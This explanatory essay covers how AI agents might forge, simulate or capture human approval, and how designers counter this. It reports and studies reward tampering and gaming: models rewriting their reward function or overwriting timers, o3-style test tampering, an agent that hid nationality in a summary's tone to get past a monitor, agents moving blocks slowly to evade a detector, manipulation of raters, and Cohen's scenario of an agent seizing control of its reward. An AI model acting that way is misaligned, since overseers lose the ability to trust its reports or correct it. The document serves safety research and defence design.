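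Other products differ in who presents the request. In Proof's x401 system, the agent presents the action to the user for review and biometric authorisation, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. A hardware-protected key then signs evidence of what the user agreed to. Unless a trusted component also displays the terms, the design has the weakness Weng describes, and the signature makes a misleading request look better supported than it is.

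### The database deletion, with a signed approval

Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, specifies an approval that covers one action, expires quickly and works once. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that standardises internet protocols, and it carries no endorsement from that body. It is detailed enough to apply to the database:

1. Before any request, the manager's phone creates a private key in its secure hardware. An enrolment service checks the platform's evidence that the key is really there and registers the matching public key.
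2. The agent proposes the deletion. The gate describes it in a fixed format: the type of action is "database.delete", "backups" is "keep", and "database" is "customers-eu".
3. The phone displays exactly these details. The format has no field for comments, so the agent can't add that the database is an empty test copy.
4. The manager approves, and the phone signs a token. The token holds a digest of the action, a digest of the text on the screen, a single-use number, an issue time, an expiry time and the phone's own report on whether its software is intact.
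5. The gate computes both digests again from the command it is about to run, and checks the signature against the registered key. It also checks the expiry time, the phone's report and whether it has seen the number before.
6. If every check passes, the gate records the number as used and runs the deletion.

The order in the last step protects the real approval. If the gate recorded the number as soon as it received a token, before checking it, an attacker could submit a damaged copy first and the gate would reject the genuine token as a repeat.

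If the agent tries to use the approval for a different database, the action digest no longer matches and the gate rejects the request. A second deletion with the same token fails because the gate has already recorded the token's number. Waiting until the evening also fails, since Thallapelly recommends a token lifetime of at most two minutes. The gate enforces its own maximum as well, because the phone chooses the expiry time and is the part of the system that Thallapelly trusts least.

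The gate must get its details from its own records, not from the agent. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* likewise recommends that, when access to company data is granted, the service making the change should read the approved account and access level from the approval record. Schrock's related draft, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), adds that whoever starts an action must not approve it, and that a refused authorisation becomes permanently unusable. The second rule would stop an agent from taking the same refused authorisation to another gate, although the agent could presumably file a new request.

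The digest of the displayed text shows what the phone signed, but not that the screen actually displayed that text or that anyone read it. A fully compromised phone could show the manager something else and still report that its software is intact.

The other weakness is that facts can change after the approval. Suppose the company adds a detail to the request, "last opened 11 months ago", and the accountants open the database a minute after the manager approves. Every digest still matches, although the statement is now false. Thallapelly therefore requires the system that carries out an action to recheck such facts itself.

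### Knowing a person is not enough to sign for her

An agent with a perfect model of the manager could write her emails, pass a quiz about her past and type "yes" exactly when she would have, but it still couldn't sign for her. Her phone generated the private key at random, so knowing her character, memories or habits doesn't help anyone work it out. To get a signature, the agent would have to break the cryptography, gain control of the key or get her to use it.

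A good enough model of someone's body could reproduce their face or voice, so a face check needs to detect fakes, whereas checking a digital signature only requires arithmetic.

A signature therefore resists forgery, and it resists simulation unless the manager has authorised the simulation. If she gave her key to a program that signed whatever a model predicted she would approve, the gate would accept every signature.

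A signature also doesn't show that she thought about the request or was free to refuse it. Thallapelly forbids verifiers from treating a valid token as proof of comprehension or consent, and Gervais accepts that even a well-designed process can't prove understanding or freedom from coercion. The agent can't use the perfect model to sign for her, but could use it to predict which wording and what time of day would get her to sign.

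The table shows how far each mechanism helps against the three failures, assuming that every route to the action goes through the gate.

| Mechanism | Spoofing | Simulation | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed "yes" or log entry | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Signature from a key the agent can't use | Strong | Strong, unless the approver hands over the key | No protection |
| One-time challenge and expiry | Stop reuse of old approvals | No protection on their own | No protection |
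| User-presence test on separate hardware | Shows that somebody touched the device | Stops a model acting alone | No protection |
| User verification | Narrows the signer to people who can unlock the device | Stops a model that can't unlock the device | No protection |
| Liveness check | As good as its detection of fakes | As good as its detection of fakes | No protection |
| Trusted path | Stops software from answering the prompt | Stops software from answering the prompt | Protects the approval screen, but not what the approver hears elsewhere |
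| Text built from the observed action | Exposes requests that understate the action | No protection | Corrects false descriptions where the analyzer can read the action |
| Binding to the executed action | Stops an approval from covering a different action | No protection | No protection |

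## Why a system rewarded by approval may interfere with it

A signature can keep an agent from opening a gate without the manager, but it doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve. That depends largely on training, which often uses a person's input as the reward. Suppose the company trains its storage agent on the manager's ratings. She inspects and scores each clean-up, and training makes whatever behavior preceded the high scores more likely. She wants tidy storage and intact data, but the training process receives only her score.

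This kind of training is called reinforcement learning. It adjusts the agent's policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that total reward goes up over time.

Such an agent might get more reward by interfering with the scores than by cleaning up well. Whether it could depends on the set-up, and one can often work this out on paper. Finding out whether a trained agent actually interferes takes experiments, because the agent may never discover the opportunity, or training may have given it other aims.

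### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams. These have square nodes for the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes for utility (the quantity the agent maximises) and round nodes for everything else, called chance nodes. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For the storage agent, the solid arrows might form three routes to reward:

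- clean-up → state of the storage → manager's opinion → rating → reward
- clean-up → agent's report → manager's opinion → rating → reward
- clean-up → stored rating → reward, if the agent can write to the system that holds the ratings

An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. So influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its utility. The manager's opinion lies on such a path, so the agent may have a reason to change it, but her salary isn't on one as long as nothing the agent does affects it.

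The test can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow in the diagram means only that one thing can depend on another. If the manager ignores the agent's reports, a flattering report gains the agent nothing, even though the arrow is in the diagram.

An action may also affect reward by several routes at once. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, separate the routes with the example of a system that picks posts to get clicks. A post affects clicks directly, and also by changing the user's opinions. Write *U*(*d*, *o*) for the clicks that post *d* gets from a user with opinion *o*, and *O*(*d*) for the opinion she has after seeing *d*. Now keep the system's usual post *d*₀ on the screen, but give the user the opinion that some other post *d* would have produced. If

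*U*(*d*₀, *O*(*d*)) ≠ *U*(*d*₀, *O*(*d*₀)),

then her opinion affects clicks even when the post stays the same, and the system can gain or lose by influencing it.

Sometimes an agent has a reason to influence something only to get information from it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a fitness tracker system that has a reason to change the wearer's physical activity for its own sake, but has a reason to change the step count or the tracker's firmware only to get better information. Similarly, an agent whose reward is its manager's rating gains from a high rating, while an agent whose reward depends on what she really wants, with the rating only as evidence of that, gains from an accurate one. Some training methods use this difference to remove the gain from interference.

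### Tampering with the function, its inputs or the person

The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that an agent tampers with the function if it improperly changes the program, its output or the feedback that people use to update it. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. An agent tampers with the inputs if it instead feeds the program false information, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived. In most specification gaming, the agent finds a behaviour that a badly written reward function happens to reward, without tampering with the function or its inputs.

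Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. At each time step the agent receives

*R* = *a* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *b* × (rocks in the goal area),

where *a* and *b* can each be −1 or +1. They start the wrong way round, with *a* = −1 and *b* = +1. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both values. Two other tiles let the agent flip the values itself. The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the agent's main plans pay as follows at each step once it has finished pushing:

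| Plan | *a* | *b* | Reward the agent receives | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then push in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and push in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip *a*, then push in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

Flipping *a* gives the agent the most reward, although the user would be better off if the agent had done nothing. Even staying away from the user gives the agent twice as much reward as accepting the correction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues count this avoidance as tampering too, because the design assumes that the agent won't dodge its updates.

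Tampering usually takes longer, so it earns more reward only for an agent that plans far enough ahead. Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps to set up, while flipping *a* and collecting everything takes 30. If we ignore any reward along the way, over *T* steps the honest plan earns *T* − 10 and tampering earns 3(*T* − 30), so tampering earns more whenever *T* exceeds 40.

Trained agents do act on the incentive in this toy world. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* used a version of the grid in which the agent can change the reward by pushing words around. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to increase its reward this way. It collected more reward than an agent designed not to tamper but was much worse at gathering diamonds, so a developer who watched only the reward would have picked the wrong agent.

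Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate input tampering with an agent that sees only four tiles and a reward function that counts the diamonds in that view. By visiting a special tile, the agent can stick a picture of a diamond over part of its camera lens. With four pictures in place, it can walk to the goal area and collect the reward for four diamonds in a world that contains one. The pictures also blind the agent, which is a drawback. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one instead and still see where it was going, which would make tampering more attractive.

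When the reward comes from someone's feedback, that person becomes a target too. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post on the Alignment Forum that people have to observe behaviour before they can judge it, so their preferences lie on the path from the agent's behaviour to its reward. This holds even if the agent acts only once. An AI helper that points out errors may make the person harder to fool, but she stays on the path, and the agent gains a reason to deceive the helper as well.

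*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes an algorithm that earns reward when the user enters a secret password. The algorithm therefore has an incentive to tell her the password while nominally asking for it. She then types the correct password herself, but this no longer shows that she already knew it. In approval-gate terms, an agent that overwrites a stored rating is spoofing, and one that manipulates the rater is attempting capture.

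### Would an advanced agent seize control of its reward?

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably interfere with how its reward is provided, with fatal results for humanity. They begin by assuming away the problem of specifying what people want. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

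The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward equals the number on the box, and that reward equals the number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the reward will match the paper, and the agent will then try to maximise what the camera sees. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or meddling humans, so the agent would compete with people for every joule on Earth.

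In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this argument. One is that an advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. An agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games, for instance, must work out in the first few rounds of each what scores points. One objection is that a system may finish learning before anyone uses it. A LessWrong commenter on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* says a deployed system will presumably have no reward signal to overwrite. Another commenter replies that future systems may keep learning in use. Cohen thinks agents that can't observe their reward after deployment will be of limited use in some settings, which seems right for open-ended work but not for a narrow task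 that never changes.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving something up to get information when the information is worth it. This assumption may not hold, and Cohen has designed an agent that violates it. He considers that agent a special case, and expects normal progress in the field to produce agents that plan rationally in this way unless someone deliberately prevents it.

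The agent will run a test only if it finds the camera hypothesis roughly as plausible as the box hypothesis. A chess program would never test the hypothesis "I am on Earth, inside a computer that rewards me when it registers a win", because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler. Cohen accepts this but argues that an agent that works in the wider world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the more complicated hypothesis adds little to what it must already understand. He leaves open whether developers could train in a strong enough preference for the intended hypothesis.

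The test must be cheap as well. Let *p* be the probability that the camera hypothesis is right, *g* the extra reward per step that the agent could then secure, *N* the number of future steps it cares about and *c* the cost of the test. Testing pays if

*p* × *g* × *N* > *c*.

With *p* = 0.01, *g* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, the agent has to care about its rewards over more than 500 steps. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would leave the camera alone. The cost should also include the risk that people see the test and switch the agent off, though Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find a low-risk test.

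Once the agent knows that only the camera matters, it needs a way to protect the camera from everyone else. A premise of the argument is that a rich enough set of possible actions includes one. Cohen suggests that developers could make this premise false by sealing the agent in an enclosure with the person who rewards it, letting it act only by showing her text, and ending its task before she leaves. The agent might still manipulate her into giving high ratings, but it would have no reason to influence what happened after she left.

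The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable opponent whenever winning is possible. Other AI systems of similar ability might be able to defend people against such an agent. Cohen replies that these defenders would want to secure their own rewards, so the rogue agent could offer to secure theirs along with its own. But the defenders would accept only if the earlier assumptions were true of them too. A defender that cares only about its next few rewards would gain nothing from a promise about the distant future.

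The conclusion is so extreme because it involves an agent with the power to defeat humanity, but an agent can corrupt a rating without that power. Cohen doubts that a moderately capable agent would try, because people would shut it down for doing anything that looked bad. This assumes that people would notice, and OpenAI took three months to find out that its research model had spent a stranger's test currency.

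### Whether reward becomes the goal

Cohen's argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions to get reward. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his site TurnTrout. He argues that reward changes the agent's policy without necessarily becoming one of the agent's goals.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins then, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button produces reward. Its training has not made it seek button presses, so it has no particular reason to press the button itself. It may even have a reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing the button would weaken its habit of clearing up rubbish.

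Turner disputes the common objection that training must eventually produce agents that seek reward because it selects the agents that get the most. Evolution, Turner responds, selected people for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

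Cohen expects the comparison with evolution to become less reassuring as training methods improve. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training program with a good model of the world can test a policy on situations that have never occurred. He also thinks the disagreement is partly about wording. Turner would say that a program "just wants to win at chess", while Cohen would say that it firmly believes reward comes from winning. On either description, the program is safe only if training gives it a very strong preference for the task over the reward signal, and the substantive disagreement is about how often training does that.

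Turner's essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world, though he expected similar conclusions to hold for many other methods. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would show when reward is the target.

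Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system knows nothing about reward early in training, so training has no thoughts of reward to reinforce. But language models first learn from huge amounts of text, some of it about reward. In a later post on TurnTrout, he concedes that training could reinforce such thoughts, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that standard training won't spontaneously produce a system that both tampers with its reward and prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing it without reward more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks.

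A model might interfere with approval even if it isn't aiming for reward itself. One LessWrong commenter suggests that OpenAI's o3 was trying to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earned reward than to what people intended, so tampering with tests could count as solving it. If a task counts as finished only when the manager approves, such a model has a reason to get her approval by any means that works, much like the models that invented approvals to finish somebody's job.

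### What trained language models have done

In the best-known experiment on this, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models in a series of environments that invited increasingly serious exploits. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, something they had not been trained to do. By Turner's count, a model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that neither retraining the models not to exploit their environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

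Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, while the review calls it striking that the models tampered at all. Both readings are reasonable. A model that ignores an opportunity to tamper 3,999 times out of 4,000 evidently doesn't have reward as its main goal. But rare behaviour matters in training, because training strengthens whatever is rewarded. At the same rate, a million training episodes would contain about 240 successful tamperings, each with a high reward.

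The training sequence was artificial, and according to the review, it is uncertain whether models would learn to tamper under natural conditions. In a later experiment without the escalating sequence, described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), researchers trained models on demonstrations of low-stakes reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the intended task. The models then exploited rewards in new environments, and in some cases they also misbehaved in ways unlike anything in the training. This shows that reward hacking can spread from minor cases, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would discover for itself, because the researchers supplied the first examples.

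Evaluators have also found exploits in models that nobody had trained for such an experiment. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists several cases from 2025, all in models that are now old. The evaluator METR reported reward hacking by o3 and similar behaviour by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Palisade Research saw o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 game a chess task. Turner classes nearly all such behaviour as specification gaming, because the models found unintended solutions and left the reward process alone. The line between specification gaming and input tampering isn't always clear, though. One LessWrong commenter describes a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. Another replies that the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this input tampering.

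The password guessing in Anthropic's login-screen tests, described earlier, is closer to forging approval. It carried over completely from the flawed training tasks to new ones, but the new tasks also had login screens, so the result doesn't show that models would go on to attack the ratings themselves.

A model can also know how to fool its evaluator without doing so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures the two separately. In one test, a judge reads a model's reasoning on a coding task and gives separate scores from 0 to 5 for how clearly the model assesses whether its solution is correct and how specifically it predicts what the evaluator will accept. A prediction score of 4 requires the model to link the expected result to a particular feature of the evaluator. Training on instructions and human feedback appeared to improve models' knowledge of the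 evaluator, as measured by direct questions, while their safety behaviour partly kept this knowledge from leading to reward hacking. A developer who counts only exploits will therefore miss this knowledge in models that don't act on it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) acknowledges that most known reward hacking has been benign and that developers can typically stop it by changing the objective. It argues that this will not last, because a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. The argument applies only to systems that pursue such an objective, and Turner's doubts about whether training produces them apply here too.

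## Training methods that take away the gain from interference

If editing the stored ratings raises the storage agent's reward, training pushes it towards editing them. Developers can guard the ratings, but only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Several training methods instead try to ensure that the agent gains nothing from interference, even if nobody notices it.

### Decoupled approval

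Ordinarily the agent carries out an action and the manager rates that same action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separated the two. Their method, decoupled approval, works like this at each step:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws another action from the same policy, independently, and asks the manager how good an idea that one would be.
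3. The manager's rating arrives, though the action in step 1 may have corrupted it.
4. Training uses the rating to make the judged action more or less likely. It learns nothing from the action carried out.

The manager has to take long-term consequences into account, because training uses only the immediate rating and never adds up rewards from later steps.

If the manager rated every action before the agent took it, no action could corrupt its own rating, but the agent would have to wait for her each time. Decoupled approval might give similar protection without the wait. The agent may still sometimes edit the ratings, but the benefit goes to whichever action the manager happens to be judging.

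The proof is short. Write *π*(*k*) for the probability that the policy picks action *k*, and *θ* for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy. The score function, ∇ log *π*(*k*), is the direction in which to change *θ* to make *k* more likely, and training moves *θ* that way in proportion to the rating. Let *δ*(*k*) be the manager's honest approval of *k*, and *C*(*a*) the amount that carrying out *a* adds to the incoming rating. The average update is

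E[(*δ*(*k*) + *C*(*a*)) ∇ log *π*(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) ∇ log *π*(*k*)] + E[*C*(*a*)] × E[∇ log *π*(*k*)].

The corruption splits off as a product of two averages because the agent draws *a* and *k* independently. The last factor is always zero:

E[∇ log *π*(*k*)] = Σ *π*(*k*) × ∇*π*(*k*)/*π*(*k*) = ∇ Σ *π*(*k*) = ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. An influence that doesn't depend on the judged action therefore cancels out, leaving only the honest approval.

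If the manager instead judges the action that the agent carried out, *a* and *k* are the same and the average no longer splits. The corruption term becomes

E[*C*(*a*) ∇ log *π*(*a*)] = ∇ E[*C*(*a*)],

which is the direction in which expected corruption grows fastest. Training then makes tampering more likely.

### Two actions, with numbers

Suppose the storage agent has only two actions. Cleaning up deserves a rating of 1. Editing the ratings system deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. (Uesato and colleagues use the same three numbers in one of their examples.) The agent currently edits with probability *p* = 0.2. A single number *θ* controls *p* through *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*), so a positive update to *θ* makes editing more likely. The score function is 1 − *p* = 0.8 for editing and −*p* = −0.2 for cleaning up.

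When the manager rates the action carried out, the average update is

0.8 × 1 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 10 × 0.8 = +1.44,

and the agent learns to edit. With decoupled approval there are four cases:

| Carried out | Judged | Probability | Recorded rating | Score function | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up | Clean up | 0.64 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.128 |
| Clean up | Edit | 0.16 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Edit | Clean up | 0.16 | 11 | −0.2 | −0.352 |
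| Edit | Edit | 0.04 | 10 | +0.8 | +0.320 |

The contributions add up to −0.16, the same total as if the agent couldn't change the ratings, because the extra 10 points contribute −0.32 in the third row and +0.32 in the fourth.

This works only on average. A single step in which the agent edits and the manager also judges editing moves *θ* in the wrong direction, and forty times as far as a step in which both actions are honest. So corruption still makes training noisier, and the agent may need many more ratings to learn the same thing.

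Independence is also easy to lose. Uesato and colleagues adapted the method to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. At times during training, the agent favours editing. It then both edits more and asks about editing more, so questions about editing tend to coincide with inflated ratings, although neither causes the other. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making each update smaller for actions the agent asks about often. In the two-action example, the agent preferred the honest action on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, but in only 15 without it.

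### Apples and blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True reward per episode |
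|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. An agent trained on immediate approval doesn't seek out the blocks, but it throws them if it comes across them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably just bumped into the blocks.

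The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

The approver in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. A person could not supply that many ratings. She would also have to judge actions the agent never took, which is harder than judging what she has seen. On a second task, where the approver penalised tampering, agents trained with any of the approval methods tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, so decoupling made no visible difference.

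### Corruption that favours one action

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the manager's rating of every action. A bug that adds 10 to every rating would do this, as would flattery that puts her in a good mood and makes her equally generous about every action. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise their own ratings.

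Suppose the edit adds 10 only when the manager is judging an edit. The third row of the table then contributes −0.032 instead of −0.352, and the total becomes +0.16. Training now favours editing. For any *p*, the average update is

*p*(1 − *p*)(10*p* − 1),

which is negative when *p* is below 0.1 and positive when it is above. An agent that seldom edits will tend to stop, while one that already edits more than a tenth of the time will tend to do it more. This fits the suggestion by Uesato and colleagues that the method may still work if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

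Persuasion is often self-aggrandizing, meaning that it raises the manager's opinion of the action the agent took. An agent that deletes a database and convinces its manager that old databases are a security risk has raised her opinion of deletions in particular. Decoupled approval therefore works better against crude tampering with the ratings than against capture.

### Scoring plans with the current reward function

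An agent that plans ahead can judge each plan by its current reward function, even if carrying out the plan would change that function. In Uesato and colleagues' description of this approach, the agent learns a model of the world and a model of the reward, then looks for a good policy entirely inside those models. A simulated attack on the reward function can't change the copy used for scoring.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, flipping the diamond's sign and pushing everything into the goal area scored 3 per step under the altered reward function. The current function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond, so the same plan, which puts two rocks and a diamond in the goal area, scores only 1. Pushing in just the rocks scores 2, so the agent still collects rocks but no longer gains by flipping the sign.

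Whether the system lets the user correct it depends on which function it expects to follow afterwards. If it expects to follow the corrected function, it predicts a diamond in the goal area, which its current function scores at −1, so it has a reason to avoid the user. Designers can remove this reason by having the system plan as if its function will never change.

The approach also assumes that the current function measures the right things. If the function counts diamonds in a camera image, the agent can still raise its score by sticking pictures of diamonds over the lens. If the function reads the manager's ratings from a file, the agent can still raise its score by forging the file. Designers could use a frozen model of her preferences as the function, and the agent would then gain nothing by changing her mind. But the model's output would then replace her input, which is simulation.

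### Leaving a route out of the calculation

A more general method is to decide which parts of the world the agent must not use to get reward, and to ignore any reward that comes through them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a part "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to manipulate with bad results. One of the paper's examples is a person's political beliefs.

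In the earlier example of a system that picks posts, *U*(*d*, *O*(*d*)) was the number of clicks that post *d* gets after it has influenced the user's opinion. With a path-specific objective, the system instead picks the post that maximises

*U*(*d*, *O*(*d*₀)),

where *O*(*d*₀) is the opinion she would have after a default post. It can still choose a post because she will like it, but it gets no credit for clicks that come from changing her mind.

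A toy example shows the effect on behaviour. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 and a short path would earn it 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent that scores its plans as if the person stayed put expects nothing from the short path, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short path. (It doesn't help the person out, since nothing rewards that.)

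The method removes a motive for harm but doesn't prevent harm as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Their own simulation of a recommender system breaks this assumption, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and so their tastes drifted even under random recommendations. The method still slowed the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time. The recommender was a tiny neural network with one layer of 100 units.

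Applying this to approval takes some care, because if the manager's opinion of the clean-up is the only route to reward, holding it fixed leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. Designers would have to hold her standards fixed while letting her verdict vary, so they would need to know what her standards would have been without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe. They also show that decoupled approval and planning with the current reward function are special cases of their method, so both approaches depend on the same assumption of stability.

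### MONA

Some interference takes several steps. Suppose the storage agent first chooses how the manager will measure its clean-ups, and then cleans up. Ordinary training favours whichever measure makes the later scores easiest to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage with myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training adjusts each step using only that step's reward, which is the myopic part, but the reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. So the agent can learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

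Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the current step's state, reward and approval, but not those of later steps. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same feedback for both methods in each. In the first setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on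 separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, and made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which was more negative for an English applicant than for a Welsh one with the same finances. It scored higher than it could have without this information. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as anyone could without knowing it.

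The monitor may not have mattered much, although this looks like an agent learning to evade it. One run accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in the tone.

The third setting was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but an agent could push in both boxes by first blocking the camera with one of them. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

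Under MONA, the overseer has to judge the plan rather than its results. If the overseer runs the whole plan in the real world and rewards what happens, MONA becomes ordinary training. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make each loan decision and used the outcome as approval, the hints about nationality came back. The requirement is awkward in practice because most supervisors would want to see how a plan turned out before rating it.

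MONA also rules out good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could find a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but later proved brilliant. MONA doesn't help with single-step tricks either, such as telling users what they want to hear. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time unless even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. They thought people could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacking before it became catastrophic.

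*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, tested MONA with imperfect approval on the same camera grid. In the original project's data, a neural network with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5 per cent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never did, and it completed the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never exploited the camera, but it completed the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, at most about 3,000 steps compared with roughly a million in the original. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box has probably not learned to block a camera either.

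### BoMAI

Cohen's suggestion of sealing an agent in a room with the person who rewards it goes back to a theoretical design by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019). *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes this design, called BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. The person in the room, called the operator, types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0.

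BoMAI maximizes only its reward in the current episode, which is final before the operator can leave. Seizing power outside would therefore not increase that reward, even if BoMAI had worked out exactly how to do so.

But the agent also has to believe this. Its experience fits the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which somebody could change later. An agent that believed this hypothesis might trick the operator into arranging the change after leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that may use *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is ½, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about 1,000. Tracking the outside world should take extra memory, so the agent should come to prefer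 models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

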